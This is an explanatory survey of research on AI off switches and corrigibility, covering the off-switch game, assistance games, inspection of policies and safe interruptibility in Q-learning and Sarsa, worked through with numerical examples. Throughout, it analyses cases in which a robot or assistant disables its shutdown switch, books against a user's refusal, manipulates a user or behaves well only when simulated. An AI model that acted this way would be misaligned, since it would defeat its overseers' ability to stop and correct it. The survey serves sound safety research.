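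Too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a robot built for a population of customers, each of whom gives it a noisy indication of her preferences. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat these indications as noisier than they are. This increases the robot's incentive to wait, but the value it produces for customers is highest when its uncertainty matches the evidence and falls beyond that point. The loss is larger if the robot has many possible plans, which makes sense because the customer can veto a bad proposal but can't point the robot towards a better one.

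### How many mistakes are too many

Normal beliefs and this particular error curve simplify the calculation, but neither is especially realistic. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) aim to do without both. They also object that game theory assumes rational players, so an error-prone human doesn't properly belong in a game. They instead model her as rational, with a random utility function. With some probability she shares the robot's payoff, and otherwise she wants the exact opposite. Because she has only two choices, any mistake she could make is also what a rational person with the opposite preferences would choose.

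The robot doesn't know which kind of human it faces or whether its plan is good, so there are four possible games. In two of them the players want the same thing, and in the other two one player's gain is the other's loss. Averaging over all four gives

Value of waiting = P(good) × P(she is right | good) × average value of a good plan + P(bad) × P(she is wrong | bad) × average value of a bad plan

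If the human judges both good and bad plans correctly 90% of the time, waiting in the coffee example is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 5.7. The paper's proof has the correct formula, but the theorem as printed uses the probability that she is right about a bad plan instead of the probability that she is wrong. With these numbers, the printed formula gives 0.9, and the robot would wrongly decide to act.

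Wängberg and colleagues present this as a complete solution for any belief and any pattern of errors, using only five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, the average values of good and bad plans, and her accuracy on each kind. It also requires that her accuracy on good plans doesn't depend on how good they are, and likewise for bad ones. Suppose half of the good plans are worth 1 and half are worth 19, and she blocks all those worth 1 and approves all those worth 19. Her accuracy on good plans is 50% and their average value is 10, so the formula gives an average of 5 per good plan, when the true average is 9.5. A noisily rational human also makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the formula undervalues asking her.

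Allowing a bad plan and blocking a good one don't matter equally. In the coffee example, a supervisor who catches every bad plan is worth asking even if she blocks 85% of the good ones, because asking is then worth 0.15 × 7 = 1.05, while acting without asking is worth 1.

If she has the same error rate ε on good and bad plans, waiting is worth G(1 − ε) − Lε. When G is larger than L, this beats acting as long as

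ε < L / (G + L)

The table applies this to the coffee plan and two versions of the hotel example. The version with values from −40 to 60 comes from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, and Neth uses it to introduce the game.

| Robot's belief about U | Acting | Asking a rational human | Highest error rate the robot accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee: +10 (70%) or −20 (30%) | 1 | 7 | 46% |
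| Hotel: anywhere from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Hotel: anywhere from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

### Neth's objections to the guarantee

Neth uses the bottom row to argue that the off-switch game doesn't guarantee deference. An error rate above 1.2% seems entirely possible, because the assistant may mishear Alice, or she may lie to it for strategic reasons or deceive herself about what she wants. For any error rate above zero, an assistant that is confident enough would book without asking.

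At an error rate of 2%, asking is worth 39.68 and booking outright is worth 40. If Alice said no, there would be an 84% chance that she really disliked the hotel. But she would dislike it only slightly (−5 on average), whereas if she had said no by mistake, the assistant would forgo 45 by not booking, so booking against her answer is still worth about 2.8 on average.

This also separates learning Alice's answer from deferring to it. An assistant that could hear her answer and then decide for itself would have no reason to avoid hearing it, since it could always ignore her. An assistant that defers gives up that choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a standard result that free information never has negative value to a rational decision-maker. Neth replies that this result gives the assistant a reason to listen to Alice but is not enough to give it a reason to obey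 her.

Neth also argues that some agents would not want to listen to the human. The standard result, which I. J. Good proved in 1967, assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that learning is free, and that the agent is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. A designer might prefer an AI that gives extra weight to worst cases, or one that works with ranges of probabilities when the evidence is thin. Both kinds can turn down free information, the first because the information might be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real system can at best approximate it. An agent that is unsure it will update correctly can rationally refuse information in some situations.

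Neth accepts that the assistant in the hotel example is right to book if it has good reason to think that Alice will love the hotel and might misspeak, since asking her would then make her worse off on average. *The Veto Variable* describes a related result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell that when people aren't perfectly rational, an agent that works out what they want and acts on it can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally. But the off-switch game was supposed to help because nobody knows how to write down the correct reward function, and nobody knows how to write down the correct starting beliefs about human preferences either. If the assistant is confident for bad reasons, the same calculation leads it to ignore Alice.

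I think this is the strongest part of the case. The error-rate argument alone adds little, because Corollary 1 and Theorem 2 already imply that a confident robot will bypass a fallible human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Neth adds that the designer now has to get the agent's starting beliefs right, instead of its reward function.

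Neth argues that even rare failures to defer would matter, because a single one may be irreversible, and borrows an example from Russell in which an AI's plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. Neth also sees no good reason to expect failures to be rare, given how often people misreport what they want. Designers could program the AI to ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but an AI with such a poor model of people would do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. There seems to be no published reply to Neth yet.

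### Other ways to learn what the human wants

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. Suppose the coffee robot could disable its switch, read customer reviews that reveal U, and then decide. This plan is worth 7, as much as waiting for a rational human and more than the 6.06 from waiting for one with β = 5. The robot would still be uncertain about U when it disabled the switch, so uncertainty keeps the robot from disabling the switch only while the human is the robot's best source of information about U. *The Veto Variable* lists this as a third condition for deference, alongside the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

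In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns about the human's preferences before it chooses. The human first sends it her choices between pairs of options as a message. In the paper's example, the options are risottos with different amounts of butter, and she might prefer 6.5 units to 3.5. The robot uses a statistical model to estimate how much she likes every amount of butter and how uncertain each estimate is. It then acts on a new recipe, does nothing, or leaves the decision to her.

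The earlier results also hold in this setting. If the human is rational, the robot always remains under her supervision. If she makes mistakes, it remains under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility. A model that outputs a single best estimate, as standard neural networks do, fails this requirement for the same reason as the robot in Corollary 1 that is certain of her utility.

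Benavoli and colleagues criticise the 2017 analysis for treating an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, and for leaving out how the robot learns her preferences. The first criticism matters less than it seems, because the opposite utility function is only a way to represent how often she errs. The second is fair, because the robot's uncertainty must have a source.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes how a human can appear to make mistakes because she has to choose between options she can't compare. Suppose she can't rank a cheap, slow plan against an expensive, fast one, but the robot makes her choose. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot sees this as noise, so it has less reason to defer to her. The paper concludes that the robot should let her say that she can't compare the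 options.

### When the robot also has private knowledge

In the off-switch game, the human knows U and everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and let each player see only part of the situation. The players still share a payoff, and the human is perfectly rational.

In the File Deletion game, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has the following payoffs:

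| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (files not deleted) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for her decision. On version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from letting the code run, so she presses. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets it run. The average payoff is 1.

In the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When it waits, she again presses on 1.0 and lets the code run on 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, because legacy code now runs on version 1.0, where she would have stopped it for fear of a crash. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well, so the optimal assistant sometimes bypasses the human even though she is rational and shares its goals.

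The reason is the covariance between π and U. Once the assistant has seen that the code is legacy, running it is worth +3 on version 1.0, where she would press, and −1 on version 2.0, where she would let it run. Her decision is wrong in both cases, even though it is the best she can make with what she knows. Given legacy code, the covariance is −1, so she is a worse guide than a fuse. Waiting is worth −0.5 and acting is worth 1, so the assistant should act. Given modern code, the covariance is +2.5 and the assistant should wait.

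Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, even if she doesn't know the whole state of the world. If instead the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. The assistant can also always defer if it can tell her everything it knows. In the code example, if it could tell her which type of code it had, she would run only the matching pairs, and the average payoff would be 2.

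Giving the human more information does not always move the assistant towards deference, as a second version of the game shows. The code is now type A or type B, and there are three equally likely versions of her system.

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should wait for her decision with both types of code. She presses the off switch on both 1.0 and 1.1, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, she lets code run on version 1.1. Letting it run is right for type B but wrong for type A, so the assistant does better to run type A itself and wait only with type B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the assistant waits less often.

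Allowing limited communication can also make the assistant wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to the assistant's vocabulary changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

The players do so well in these games partly because waiting itself conveys information. When the assistant asks about the file deletion, a human who knows its policy can infer that the code is modern. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a proof of the same point in a game where asking and overseeing both carry a penalty. If the AI asks about every proposal, the human learns nothing about the risk from being asked. She then either corrects nothing, so the penalty for asking brings no benefit, or shuts down good proposals along with bad ones.

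Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the assistant's request implies, as real people may. Extra information still has surprising effects on deference, but now giving the human more information can also lower the shared payoff. The assistant could then have a reason to keep her less informed, even though it is trying to help her.

Garber and colleagues assume that the act of asking doesn't lower the payoff, and they credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original theorem depends on this assumption. In the confident version of the hotel example, the assistant gains 0.5 by asking, so it would book without asking if interrupting Alice lowered the payoff by more than that. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead assumes that human attention is limited and considers when to use it. It doesn't rely on the AI being uncertain about preferences.

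Garber and colleagues argue that there is reason to worry about an assistant that bypasses the human even if it does so only when this raises her payoff. The payoff function at best approximates what she wants, and she may care about things it can't express. In the model, an assistant that runs legacy code without asking earns 0.75 more on average, but that figure leaves out any wish she has to be asked before someone deletes her files.

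## How to decide which model of the human to use

The robot has a reason to leave its switch alone in the off-switch game but not in the one-decision model. Most of this difference comes from what the robot learns from the press. A model with a single decision-maker can include that information too, so the difference doesn't show that the human has to be a player.

### Turning a game into a single-agent problem

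The off-switch game is a small assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and an assistant share a reward whose parameters, θ, only the human knows. For the coffee robot, θ could be whether its plan is good.

If the human's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is a single-agent problem. Let h(s, a, θ) be the probability that the human presses. The modeller adds θ to the state, hides it from the robot and writes

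T(Off, θ | s, θ, a) = h(s, a, θ)

T(s′, θ | s, θ, a) = (1 − h(s, a, θ)) × T₀(s′ | s, a)

These are the equations for the coffee errand, except that h now also depends on θ. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and the human presses only when the plan is bad. Then h is 0 for a good plan and 1 for a bad one, so waiting is worth 7 and acting at once is worth 1. The game gave the same two values. *AvE* (2020), a paper on robot assistants, uses a similar shortcut. Its human pursues a goal, but the robot doesn't know her policy, so the transition function includes the effects of everything she does.

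The model must specify when the human would press the button and when she wouldn't, because the robot also learns from her not pressing it. Suppose the robot waits and she doesn't press. If she stops every bad plan and no good ones, the plan is certainly good. The error-prone human with β = 20 approves 62% of good plans and 27% of bad ones, so with her the chance that the plan is good is 84%. With the faulty fuse, it stays at 70%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the dependence of the robot's next belief on the entire human policy, as well as on the action it observes, as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

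That leaves the choice of rule for the human. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced in a paper of that name, looks for the best pair of policies. They show that this problem also reduces to a POMDP. An imaginary coordinator, who doesn't know θ, gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule for every value θ might take. She then applies the rule to the value she knows. If the coffee robot waits, the coordinator has four rules to choose from:

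| Rule for the human | Value |
|---|---|
| Never press | 1 |
| Always press | 0 |
| Press if the plan is bad | 7 |
| Press if the plan is good | −6 |

The number of rules grows quickly, reaching 1,024 with ten possible plans. The reduction still helps because θ is the only private information, so the coordinator doesn't have to track what each player has separately observed. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the running time by a further exponential factor, using a modified Bellman equation that doesn't assume the human is rational.

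*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that computing the best pair of policies doesn't solve the game, because real players also have to coordinate. In the file-deletion game from the previous section, suppose the assistant can show a red or a green light while it waits. If red means legacy code to both players, the human knows which type she is approving and the average payoff is 2. The opposite convention works just as well. But if each player follows a different convention, she approves exactly the wrong pairs and the average payoff is −1.5, which is worse than never running any code. The coordinator's calculation can't reveal this risk because it assumes that both players follow the same plan.

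### Good shutdown behaviour with the human as a chance node

A modeller doesn't need a second player to say what good behaviour around a switch is, either. With the human's request as a chance node, Carey and Everitt set three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human requested shutdown, the agent and any subagents would certainly shut down. This has to hold even in situations where she would never ask.
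- **Vigilance:** she requests shutdown whenever, given what she can see, letting the agent continue has a lower expected value for her than stopping it.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave her worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0.

"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" calls an agent "shutdown instructable" if it obeys shutdown instructions, keeps the human vigilant, and is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would do no net harm in expectation. The paper proves that such an agent's expected value to the human is never negative. Caution is needed because a robot could otherwise make itself indispensable, for example by holding a pan of burning oil, so that even a vigilant human wouldn't switch it off.

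The guarantee is only a lower bound. A human who knows nothing about the coffee plan and never presses the shutdown button still counts as vigilant, because the plan is worth 1 on average. With a better-informed human, the same obedient robot is worth 7.

Whether the human is vigilant also depends on the agent, even when her rule for pressing the button is fixed. Suppose the plan is bad with probability 0.4, so that its average value is −2, and she presses only when the robot beeps. If the robot beeps at every bad plan, she is vigilant. If it never beeps, she never presses, although she should stop the plan because its average value is negative. Carey and Everitt therefore treat shutdown instructability as a joint property of an agent and a particular human.

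Carey and Everitt contrast it with shutdown alignment, which requires only that the agent shuts down when it should. The robot that disables its switch, reads the reviews and abandons bad plans is shutdown aligned, but it is no use to a human who changes her mind for a reason the reviews don't mention. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it always stops at the right time. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's value to her would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down. They prove that an agent remains at least as good for the human as shutting it down, under every change of mind that leaves her vigilance intact, if and only if it is obedient and ensures that she is vigilant.

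Vigilance and caution are hard to check because both refer to the human's true utility. As Carey and Everitt admit, an engineer who knew that utility could simply program the agent to maximise it.

Whether the diagram shows the human as a circle or a square therefore matters less than it seems, because the agent's best action depends on whether the press carries information and whether the human responds to the agent's policy. The questions below start with the simplest model and add to it only where the human's behaviour requires it.

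### Does the press depend on something the agent does not know?

If the human presses the shutdown button at five o'clock every day, the modeller can include the time in the state and use an ordinary MDP. If she presses it because she can smell that the milk is off and the robot can't, the model needs a hidden state.

The hidden fact must also be relevant to the robot's objective, since otherwise the covariance is zero. If the human sometimes presses the button because she has a train to catch, someone modelling a single decision can average those days into p.

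A hidden state helps only if the AI system reasons about it correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests this with a variant of the supervision POMDP, a model in which a human recommends actions and an AI system decides whether to follow them. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the AI system believe that the risky action is worth 54 when θ is 1.

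The faulty AI prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so the human's advice can't change its choice. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if she gives perfect advice and the AI uses it optimally in the other 95%, the average is about −1.05.

Carey then adds a shutdown command that the AI can choose whether to obey. The faulty AI ignores it because it is certain that carrying on is better than stopping. If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to stop on command, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the AI ignores her. That yields 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the AI can take a route on which the command isn't available, the faulty version takes that route and the human again expects a loss.

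The size of these losses depends on Carey's numbers. With the same payoffs and an error rate below about 6%, the game without a shutdown command would have a positive value. More generally, people want an off switch in case everything else fails, including the robot's beliefs about their preferences. Neth's argument about overconfident assistants leads to the same worry.

Hard-coding the shutdown takes it out of the agent's control and puts it back in the transition function, which again gives the agent a reason to avoid it. It therefore makes sense to do the calculation twice, once for an agent with the beliefs its designer intended and once for an agent that is confidently wrong and treats the button press as a power cut.

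### Does it depend on the agent's whole policy?

For the earlier one-decision robot with R_act = 10, R_off = 0 and p = 0.3, leaving the switch alone is worth 7 and disabling it is worth 10. If the human inspects the robot's program before she starts it, and never starts a robot that would disable its switch, then disabling is worth 0 because such a robot never runs. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 7.

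Inspections can miss things. If she detects a disabling policy with probability q, that policy is worth (1 − q) × 10. Leaving the switch alone is better when

(1 − q) × 10 < 7, so q > 0.3

The threshold for q equals p. With R_off at 0, each policy is worth 10 times its chance of finishing the task, so the inspection has to be more likely to catch a disabling policy than the human is to press later. If the plan is so alarming that p is 0.9, q has to exceed 0.9.

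The inspection also has to let her tell the two policies apart. If she wrongly rejects a harmless robot with probability f, leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − f) × 7, and q has to exceed 0.3 + 0.7f, which is 0.44 when f = 0.2.

The table compares three supervisors, each of whom presses with probability 0.3 if the robot leaves its switch alone.

| Supervisor | Leave | Disable | Simplest adequate model |
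|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random; the plan is worth 10 | 7 | 10 | MDP |
| Presses if the plan is bad; it is worth +10 or −20 | 7 | 1 | POMDP |
| Inspects the policy perfectly, then presses at random; the plan is worth 10 | 7 | 0 | Policy-dependent environment |

A record of presses by a robot that never touched its switch would look the same in all three rows.

No transition function over the robot's ordinary states and actions can represent the inspection. Before the human decides, a robot that would disable its switch and one that wouldn't are in the same state and have done nothing yet. The human starts only one of them, based on what each would do in a state that the robot she doesn't start may never reach. Adding the history to the state doesn't help, since their histories are identical too.

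*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learning in problems of this kind. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if she expects the player to take that box alone. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based agent, which learns an estimated value for each action, can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is optimal given that the agent has that policy.

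Leaving the switch alone fails this condition, even though it is the best policy for the robot. The human starts the robot if it has that policy. Once the robot is running, the inspection is over, and disabling the switch is worth 10 while leaving it alone is worth 7.

To see what happens during learning, suppose the human runs the program once in a simulator and rejects it if it disables the switch. If the robot disables the switch with probability x, its average reward is

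(1 − x) × (7 + 3x)

This falls from 7 at x = 0 to 4.25 at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = 1. But whenever the human starts the robot, disabling the switch earns 3 more than leaving it alone. A learner that compares actions only within those runs will raise x, and the human will start the robot less and less often.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes the work of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Here, the modeller could list the complete policies and compare their average rewards with the inspection included. Choosing a policy is then in effect a single action, and the problem is an ordinary MDP again. This works only if the robot cannot change its policy after it starts. If it can, it will disable the switch, and a good inspector will have foreseen that.

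Learning may also never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases a learner normally can't converge to it. For example, suppose the robot could disable the switch at the plug or at the fuse box, and the human guards whichever one the robot's program is more likely to choose. The other is then always more attractive, so a robot that favours either has a reason to change.

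An inspector can also respond to how the robot would behave in situations that never arise. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that simulate the agent to find out what it would have done. In one, the agent gains 1 if it would have taken the same action had all its past rewards been 0, and loses 1 otherwise. A supervisor could likewise simulate how the robot would act in her absence and refuse to start it if the simulated robot does harm. In the earlier three-course example, hidden harm was worth about 82 and acceptable conduct 60, so one such inspection at the start would deter hidden harm if the chance of detection were above about 0.27. In practice, though, a robot that can recognise a simulator may behave well only there.

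### Would she change her rule if its consequences changed?

A supervisor can know more than the robot and still follow a fixed rule. Kenton and colleagues propose a two-part test for agency. The experimenter first changes what the press does, makes sure the supervisor knows, gives her time to adjust, and checks whether her rule changes. The experimenter then disconnects the press from everything it affects and repeats the change. If her rule still changes, she isn't choosing it for its consequences.

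Suppose the robot's plans are worth anywhere from −40 to 60 to the human, with every value equally likely, and restarting the robot after a shutdown has a value of −10 to her. She presses the shutdown button only if a plan is worth less than −10, which happens 30% of the time. If engineers make restarting easier and raise that value to 0, she presses for any plan worth less than 0, which happens 40% of the time. A modeller who copied p = 0.3 from records made before the change would underestimate how often she presses.

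If the engineers made the change without telling her, the old records would still predict her behaviour until she noticed. Kenton and colleagues make a general distinction between changes made before the players choose their policies and changes made afterwards. The modeller therefore has to decide what period the model should cover. For example, if a company rule about when to stop the robot can change only at an annual review, a chance node is good enough for modelling next week but not next year.

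Kenton and colleagues similarly point out that a thermostat won't adapt if somebody rewires its heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. A trained policy with frozen parameters is like the thermostat, and the training process is like the designers. So once a robot is in use, the human may be the only one who adapts, and it can make more sense to model her as the player and the robot as a fixed rule.

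A chance node can also hide a connection to real people. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Under an earlier analysis, the design counted as safe because the diagram showed no incentive for the system to influence the user's opinions. But if engineers fitted the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and then the system's policy, so the system would in effect be adapting to how it influences people. The same could happen to a robot trained against a simulated supervisor if engineers fitted the simulation to real presses.

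The test has limits with people. The proof that it recovers the right diagram assumes that everyone responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make a wide range of changes. But a supervisor may fail to adjust because they are slow to notice a change.

### Do both sides learn?

If only the human learns, the modeller can sometimes include her learning in the state, as Chen and colleagues did with trust. Leaving it out can do harm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated a robot helping people who were still learning which of several options gave the best rewards. When the robot had the right model of how they learned, it improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner. When it assumed that they already knew the best option and only made occasional random mistakes, they could end up worse off than with no help. Similarly, a new supervisor's early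 presses may be a poor guide to what she wants.

If the robot is learning too, each side's data about the other goes out of date. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who play the same game many times. The human's preferences can change between rounds, but the algorithms require the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. The paper proves fundamental limits to learning the best assistance without that restriction.

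In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati also let both sides learn. A trained agent with a frozen policy proposes an action at each step. A control layer chooses whether to "play" the action or "ask" about it, while the human chooses whether to "trust" the agent or "oversee" it. She can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati give her no override when the layer plays, to isolate the agent's own incentive to defer.

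Their main theorem states that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some state, the human doesn't lose by it. It rests on two assumptions:

- The game is a Markov potential game. Whenever one player alone changes policy, a single shared quantity changes by exactly as much as that player's own value.
- The rest of the human's value, outside that shared quantity, doesn't fall when the AI stops asking.

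Both hold automatically if the two players have the same reward, but then we learn little from the theorem, since anything that benefits one player benefits the other.

Overman and Bayati also describe a version in which the AI and the human have separate rewards and the human can correct the AI only by shutting it down. The AI's gain from playing rather than asking is the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of carrying on. If the chance is 0.3 and the value is 10, the AI gains 3, the same as the robot gains by disabling its switch. The human's gain is the same chance multiplied by the plan's value to her, plus the reward she would have lost by being asked.

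The guarantee depends on the assumption that the plan is worth at least as much to the human as to the AI. If it were worth 10 to the AI and −20 to her, the AI would still gain 3 by not asking, and she would lose 6, less the cost of being asked. The assumption excludes the main case in which she would want an off switch. The potential-game condition is even stricter. In a single-step version, it holds only if the plan is worth exactly the same to both, which can be shown by adding up the players' gains and losses around the four pairs of moves.

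A weaker result also holds for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward stays within κ of a shared reward at every step, a switch to playing that benefits the AI lowers the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, this bound is 4, on a scale where a reward of 1 per step is worth 100.

Another theorem limits how much safe corrections can reduce the agent's performance on its original task, provided that each correction reduces it only slightly. Shutdown usually doesn't meet this condition, because it gives up all the reward the agent would have received afterwards. The bound applies to shutdown only if stopping is close to the best thing to do.

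Overman and Bayati tested the shared-reward version on 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock. They fine-tuned one language model to decide when to ask and another to play the human. After training, the first model asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the second oversaw at 99.8% and 2.7%. The two models learned to coordinate without communicating, but they had the same reward, the researchers had built the risks into the scenarios, and no real people took part. In a simpler test on a grid with lava, Overman and Bayati gave the two players different penalties for asking and overseeing. The players then settled on different rates of intervention but still avoided the lava.

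## How learning algorithms treat a human interruption

In the calculations so far, the modeller gives the robot a transition table. A robot that learns by trial and reward has only a log of its actions, their rewards and the states that followed, and its designer decides how to record a human's interventions in that log. Suppose the robot chooses to deliver a coffee and the human makes it stop. The designer can record the action as a delivery that failed, which treats the intervention as a change of state, like the press in the transition model of the human. Or the designer can record the action as stopping, which treats the intervention as a replacement of the robot's action. The same algorithm can learn opposite policies from the two logs.

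Most of this research concerns interruptions, in which a human overrides the robot's actions for a while and then lets it continue. Permanent shutdown raises further problems, discussed at the end of this section.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then the human has to shut the robot down and carry it back in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to walk out, a trip is worth 0.5 on average. A robot that counts the interventions as part of its task therefore learns to stay indoors, although its designer wanted it to prefer the outdoor work.

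Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn the task as if nobody would interrupt it again. They describe an interruption scheme with three parts:

- **I**, the initiation function, gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should start after a given history. It might respond to a cliff edge or to a signal from an operator's remote control.
- **θ** is an upper limit on the probability that the override takes effect. It can change from step to step.
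- **π_INT** is the policy that the robot follows during the interruption, such as stepping back from the cliff.

If π is the robot's own policy and h is the history so far, the robot's actual behaviour is a mixture:

INT(π)(a | h) = θ × I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ × I(h)) × π(a | h)

I and θ are part of the agent, not its environment. They describe what the robot's program does after someone presses the button, but not how likely someone is to press it.

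A policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is some sequence of θ that rises to 1 and makes the following gap shrink to zero:

value of the best uninterrupted policy from here − value of π from here

"Here" means the point the robot has reached after many interruptions, and both values are calculated as if there will be no more. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the gap, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

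The policy that earns the most reward under interruption generally fails this test, because it avoids situations in which the human would intervene. A robot following a policy that passes ignores the possibility of interruption, like the robot whose designer made it believe that p was 0. It would carry coffee by the stairs even if an interruption there would make it fall. Orseau and Armstrong recognise a related problem with scheduled interruptions. If a robot has to stop at 2 a.m. every night, it should put things in order beforehand, and they think this may require a completely different solution.

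Policy documents use the term "interruptibility" for a different property. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls. The document recommends building the override outside the agent's reasoning loop. A robot with such an override could still learn to avoid the places where people use it.

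### One interrupted step in Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that keep a table of estimated action values and adjust one entry after each step. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the latest evidence. After the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, the algorithms update the entry as follows.

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

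Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × Q(s′, a′) ], where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next

The following example adapts the one in Orseau and Armstrong's proof. A coffee robot works at a counter and in the street outside, and its discount factor γ is 0.5.

| Place | Action | Reward | Next place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Serve | 0.9 | Counter |
| Counter | Go out | 1 | Street |
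| Street | Deliver | 1 | Counter |
| Street | Stop | 0 | Counter |

Without interruptions, the robot should go out and deliver, which earns 1 at every step and is worth 2 in total. The correct action values are 1.9 for serving, 2 for going out, 2 for delivering and 1 for stopping. Suppose the robot has already learned these values, and α is 0.1. It now goes out and earns 1, but in the street the human makes it stop. The two algorithms update the value of going out differently:

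Q-learning: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2

Sarsa: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.95

To update its estimate for going out, Q-learning uses the value of delivering, the best action available in the street, whatever the robot did there. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot took, which is stopping when a human interrupts it. After three interrupted trips in a row, Sarsa's estimate for going out is about 1.86, below the 1.9 for serving, so the robot stays at the counter except when it explores.

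The log records the forced stop as the robot stopping and earning 0, so both algorithms then make a separate update to the value of stopping and leave the value of delivering unchanged. If the log instead recorded that the robot delivered and earned 0, Q-learning would reduce the value of delivering from 2 to 1.9. In the long run, Q-learning would keep the robot at the counter if the human intervened on more than 30% of trips, which is also the threshold for Sarsa with the original log.

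Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, in their off-switch gridworld. Rainbow left the off switch alone only after they changed the code so that it learned from the action the interruption had forced on it (up) instead of the one it had proposed (left).

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. They also give a safely interruptible variant, Safe Sarsa, which updates using a next action a′ drawn from the robot's own policy, even when the human has overridden that policy. In the example, the robot's own policy would choose to deliver, so the value of going out stays at 2.

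Both proofs require the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often. If the human always stopped the robot in the street, it could never learn what delivering is worth, so θ has to start below 1 and rise slowly. With enough random exploration, one schedule that works is θ = 1 − 1/√n, where n counts visits to the state. The override then takes effect at most 90% of the time after 100 visits and at most 99% after 10,000. Another schedule is θ = 1 − 1/log t, with which the robot could still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps.

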